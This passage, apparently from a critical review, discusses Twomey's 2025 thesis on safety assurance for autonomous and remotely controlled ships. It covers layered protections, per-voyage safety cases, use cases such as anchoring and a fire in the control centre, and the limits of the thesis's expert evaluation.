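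A small survey boat is a sensible place to start because less can go wrong. *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure* (Twomey, 2025) gives the example of a battery-powered survey boat 4.5 metres long. If it sinks near the coast, divers can recover it, and its owner might accept that risk. A 3,500-ton container ship that sinks in a harbour entrance could damage the environment and disrupt the port. The survey boat could still injure a swimmer or cause a larger ship to swerve, so a lighter assurance process would have to cover harm to others as well as the loss of the boat.

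The amount of evidence should also depend on how closely people supervise the vessel. The American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, already classifies the risk of autonomous functions by level of supervision and severity of consequences. The effect on a learned component can be large. In this invented example, a boat's detector misses one vessel in 100, and an operator notices 80% of those misses:

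uncorrected misses = 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or one in 500

If the owner removes the operator and wants the same level of safety, the detector must miss no more than one vessel in 500. To show this with the usual 95% confidence, testers would need about 1,500 independent encounters without a miss, compared with about 300 for the original limit. AMLAS scoping allows the team to adjust the detector's limit to account for the operator, but the team needs evidence that the operator catches 80% of the detector's misses.

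Some evidence from a survey boat would carry over to a larger ship, such as how well operators hand over control or understand an alarm. Evidence about turning and stopping distances or the consequences of a collision would not.

### One system from ship to shore

Twomey argues that the industry should stop treating the ship as the thing to approve. The thesis defines a "Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure" that includes the vessel, the remote operations centre, the communications links, port and emergency services, and the people involved. Twomey counts 41 interested parties for a remotely controlled ship and 22 for an autonomous one. Having fewer parties doesn't make the safety case easier, because the ship's designers take over responsibilities from the shore operators.

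This wider boundary addresses a gap in oversight. A country that registers a ship has authority over the ship at sea, but not over a control centre in another country. Classification societies state that their certificates don't guarantee safety. National rules also differ. Norway requires a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and the effects, while Britain requires a risk assessment but doesn't specify the method. A company could therefore satisfy each authority separately without anyone checking how the ship, link and centre work together.

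The owner of a conventional ship mainly has to show compliance with detailed rules. Twomey wants the owner of an autonomous ship to also argue that the team has derived the right requirements for the whole system and has reduced the hazards enough. An independent assessor would then challenge the argument. The thesis does not specify who would pay the assessor or what would happen if the assessor and the regulator disagreed.

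The process also requires a new safety case for each planned voyage. The operator would build it by combining the separate cases for the ship, the control centre and the other parts. If a port sends the ship elsewhere, the operator has to reassess the risks, because the new port may forbid autonomous operation or have no tugs available.

That is a good way to catch assumptions that no longer hold, but it could take a lot of work. Twomey distinguishes three ways of controlling a function (manual, remote and autonomous) and three kinds of voyage condition (normal, foreseeable but abnormal, and emergency). This gives nine combinations for every function, even without counting differences between ports. Twomey accepts that companies may find the cost prohibitive. A practical version would probably need a standing safety case with a short list of conditions to check before each departure.

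### What SACE and AMLAS need first

Twomey's thesis names SACE and AMLAS as methods that a team could use within the larger process, and suggests SACE where traditional safety analysis isn't good enough. It doesn't alter SACE or apply it to a ship. Twomey mainly criticises both methods for needing inputs that the maritime industry often can't supply. SACE needs an existing system safety process, and AMLAS needs system safety requirements with targets for acceptable risk. Twomey writes that system safety processes in shipping are fragmented or don't exist.

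Twomey's process is meant to fill this gap but only partly does so. It sets out whom to consult, which conditions to consider and when to stop and review the risks, but it doesn't produce a numerical target. The parties decide for themselves what risk is tolerable, so a team starting AMLAS would still have to work out how often a detector may miss another vessel.

The definition of tolerable risk also needs care. Twomey starts from an international guide that refers to the "current values of society", but replaces this phrase with the requirements of the relevant stakeholders. This is easier to use, since a company can ask stakeholders what they require. Twomey counts people affected by the ship as stakeholders, but some of them, such as the crew of a fishing boat that crosses its path, may not be consulted. The definition works only if someone represents them.

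### Five layers of protection

A trained crew protects a ship by noticing small problems and fixing them before they grow. Twomey adapts an approach from the nuclear industry to replace some of that protection with a series of barriers. If one fails, the next should limit the damage.

| Layer | Loss of electrical power | Fire on the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent the problem | No single event can cut all power | Design reduces the chance of fire |
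| 2. Detect and control it | Protection and control systems respond to faults | Fire detectors raise the alarm |
| 3. Activate safety features | The ship disconnects non-essential equipment | Water sprays start automatically |
| 4. Limit the consequences | Independent power sources take over | Gas extinguishes the fire |
| 5. Get outside help | Tugs attend the ship | Firefighting vessels or salvage teams attend |

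Layer 1 covers normal operation, layers 2 and 3 cover foreseeable abnormal events, and layers 4 and 5 cover emergencies. Twomey treats the risk as intolerable once the ship reaches layer 5. Removing the crew can help in a few cases. For example, a crewless ship can release firefighting gas sooner because nobody has to leave the space first.

The table helps a team find missing safeguards, but separate safeguards can fail together, as the TIGARS team warned about cars. In the power example, one software bug could defeat layers 2 and 3. Twomey wants the layers to be as independent as possible and cites Heathrow Airport, which closed in March 2025, as a warning. Employees believed the airport's power supply was resilient because it had three connections to the national grid. During the incident, a server room overheated and staff lost remote access to some systems.

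### Four use cases at a desk

Twomey tried out the process on four situations: switching on navigation lights, anchoring, a fire in the remote operations centre, and loss of situational awareness. For each situation, Twomey compared a crewed ship with a remotely controlled one and an autonomous one.

Operating the navigation lights is a simple task that changes when a ship has no crew. On an ordinary ship, an officer switches them on, checks them by eye and replaces a failed lamp. A remote operator can check them only while the communications link is up. Twomey therefore proposes that if the link stays down beyond a set time, the ship should display the signals for a vessel "not under command", which warn others that it can't keep out of their way. A single fault could also leave the operator unable to control the lights if the shore centre's main and backup electricity supplies come from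 the same substation.

Anchoring is much harder to automate. A port may order a ship to anchor until a berth is free, and on a crewless ship nobody can release a stuck fastening or deal with a twisted chain. Two leading anchor-handling companies told Twomey that they didn't want to be on the approved supplier list for crewless vessels. They were concerned about the difficulty of automating the work, the cost, and the risk of failing to recover an anchor. Guidance from the China Classification Society requires a remotely operated device for releasing the chain, but doesn't explain what should happen if the link fails.

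One option is to leave out the anchor and use dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls the propellers and thrusters to hold the ship in place. Twomey presents this as an example of inherently safe design, which removes a hazard instead of controlling it. A ship without an anchor can't drag one across an undersea cable or pipeline. But dynamic positioning needs power, so without an anchor, a ship that loses all power would have no way to stop itself drifting.

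In the anchoring case, if the ship drifts and a tug comes to help, the collision-avoidance software may try to steer away from the tug. Someone must be able to switch the software off, even if the link to shore is down.

### When the control centre catches fire

When a fire alarm sounds on a crewed ship, the crew go to the fire, but operators in a control centre on land may have to leave the building and wait for the fire service to let them back in. Twomey lists three intervals that matter: how long the operators take to leave, how long another operator takes to assume control, and how long it takes to confirm the transfer.

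Suppose a second centre takes four minutes to assume control after the first operators leave, and two more to confirm that it has the right ship and current data. These figures are invented, but they show how a desk study can lead to a requirement:

distance without confirmed control = 10 knots × 6 minutes = 1 nautical mile

The ship's automatic fallback must therefore keep it safe for at least six minutes and one nautical mile, or bring it to a stop sooner. An analyst can work this out without going to sea, but only a test can show whether the second centre needs six minutes and whether the fallback works in a busy channel. If the transfer takes 15 minutes at night with one operator on duty, the ship travels two and a half nautical miles and the original requirement is far too weak.

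Twomey also considers people on board a ship in port. An engineer may be repairing a pump with help from a remote operator, who can start or stop it. If the operator has to leave, the engineer needs to know immediately that nobody on shore is in control.

The analysis is less convincing for autonomous ships. Twomey states that a fire in the centre has no impact on the ships' safety, but adds that operators could lose the ability to monitor a ship or intervene. If the safety case relies on those operators to catch the software's errors, losing the centre increases the risk.

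Twomey also classifies the fire inconsistently, as an emergency in one place and a foreseeable abnormal event in another. This matters because the classification determines which layers of protection should be able to cope with the fire.

### Salt on the lens

The fourth use case is closest to the subject of AMLAS. Salt, ice or spray can obscure a ship's cameras. Twomey points out that the time available to recover depends on where the ship is. A ship in empty water and steady weather may have plenty, while one near the coast in heavy traffic may have very little.

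The thesis stops there and leaves the effects of waves and spray on image-recognition software to others. A team using AMLAS would have to set limits on how long the software may take to recognise a blocked lens and how many vessels it may miss when the lens is partly blocked. It would then need images with different amounts of salt, ice and spray. Without this work, the use case identifies a hazard but provides no evidence that a particular ship can handle it.

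### What the reviewers could judge

Twomey asked outside specialists to evaluate the process in May and June 2025, through meetings, online discussions and written comments. Their backgrounds included safety engineering, maritime regulation and psychology. They broadly agreed that the process covered the main stages of a system's life, but wanted more detail on the points where responsibility passes from one party to another. Several said that few people currently have the expertise to apply it. Two called for a real-world case study.

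These comments are useful evidence about whether the process is complete and understandable, but like the SMIRK inspections, they can't show whether it works in practice. The reviewers may not have been fully independent. In the acknowledgements, Twomey thanks "friends and trusted experts" for critical evaluation of the work, and some of them may have been on the anonymous panel.

The thesis also reports that GE Marine Engine Services made early use of the process to find points where risks arise between different parties and to plan shipyard work, which reduced sources of delay. This suggests that the process can help organise a complicated project, but it isn't evidence of safety at sea.

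Twomey concludes that conventional methods would probably have missed some of the risks in the use cases. That may be true of risks that cross several organisations, such as the effect of a fire evacuation on an engineer aboard the ship, but an ordinary hazard review would probably identify a lost radio link. The thesis does not compare its process with a conventional method. A fair way to do so would be to give two equally experienced teams the same ship design, have each use one of the methods, and compare the hazards they find and the time they take.

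One passage in the thesis describes the use cases as real-world scenarios that confirmed the process's effectiveness, but the conclusion says that full-scale validation has yet to happen. The conclusion is right, because the evaluation did not include a ship actually losing its link, dropping anchor or changing control centres.

Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Twomey notes that control centres will hold fire drills anyway, and that a drill is a chance to test the ship's fallback. An operator could begin with a small survey boat in controlled waters, sound the alarm without warning, and measure how long the boat goes without confirmed control.
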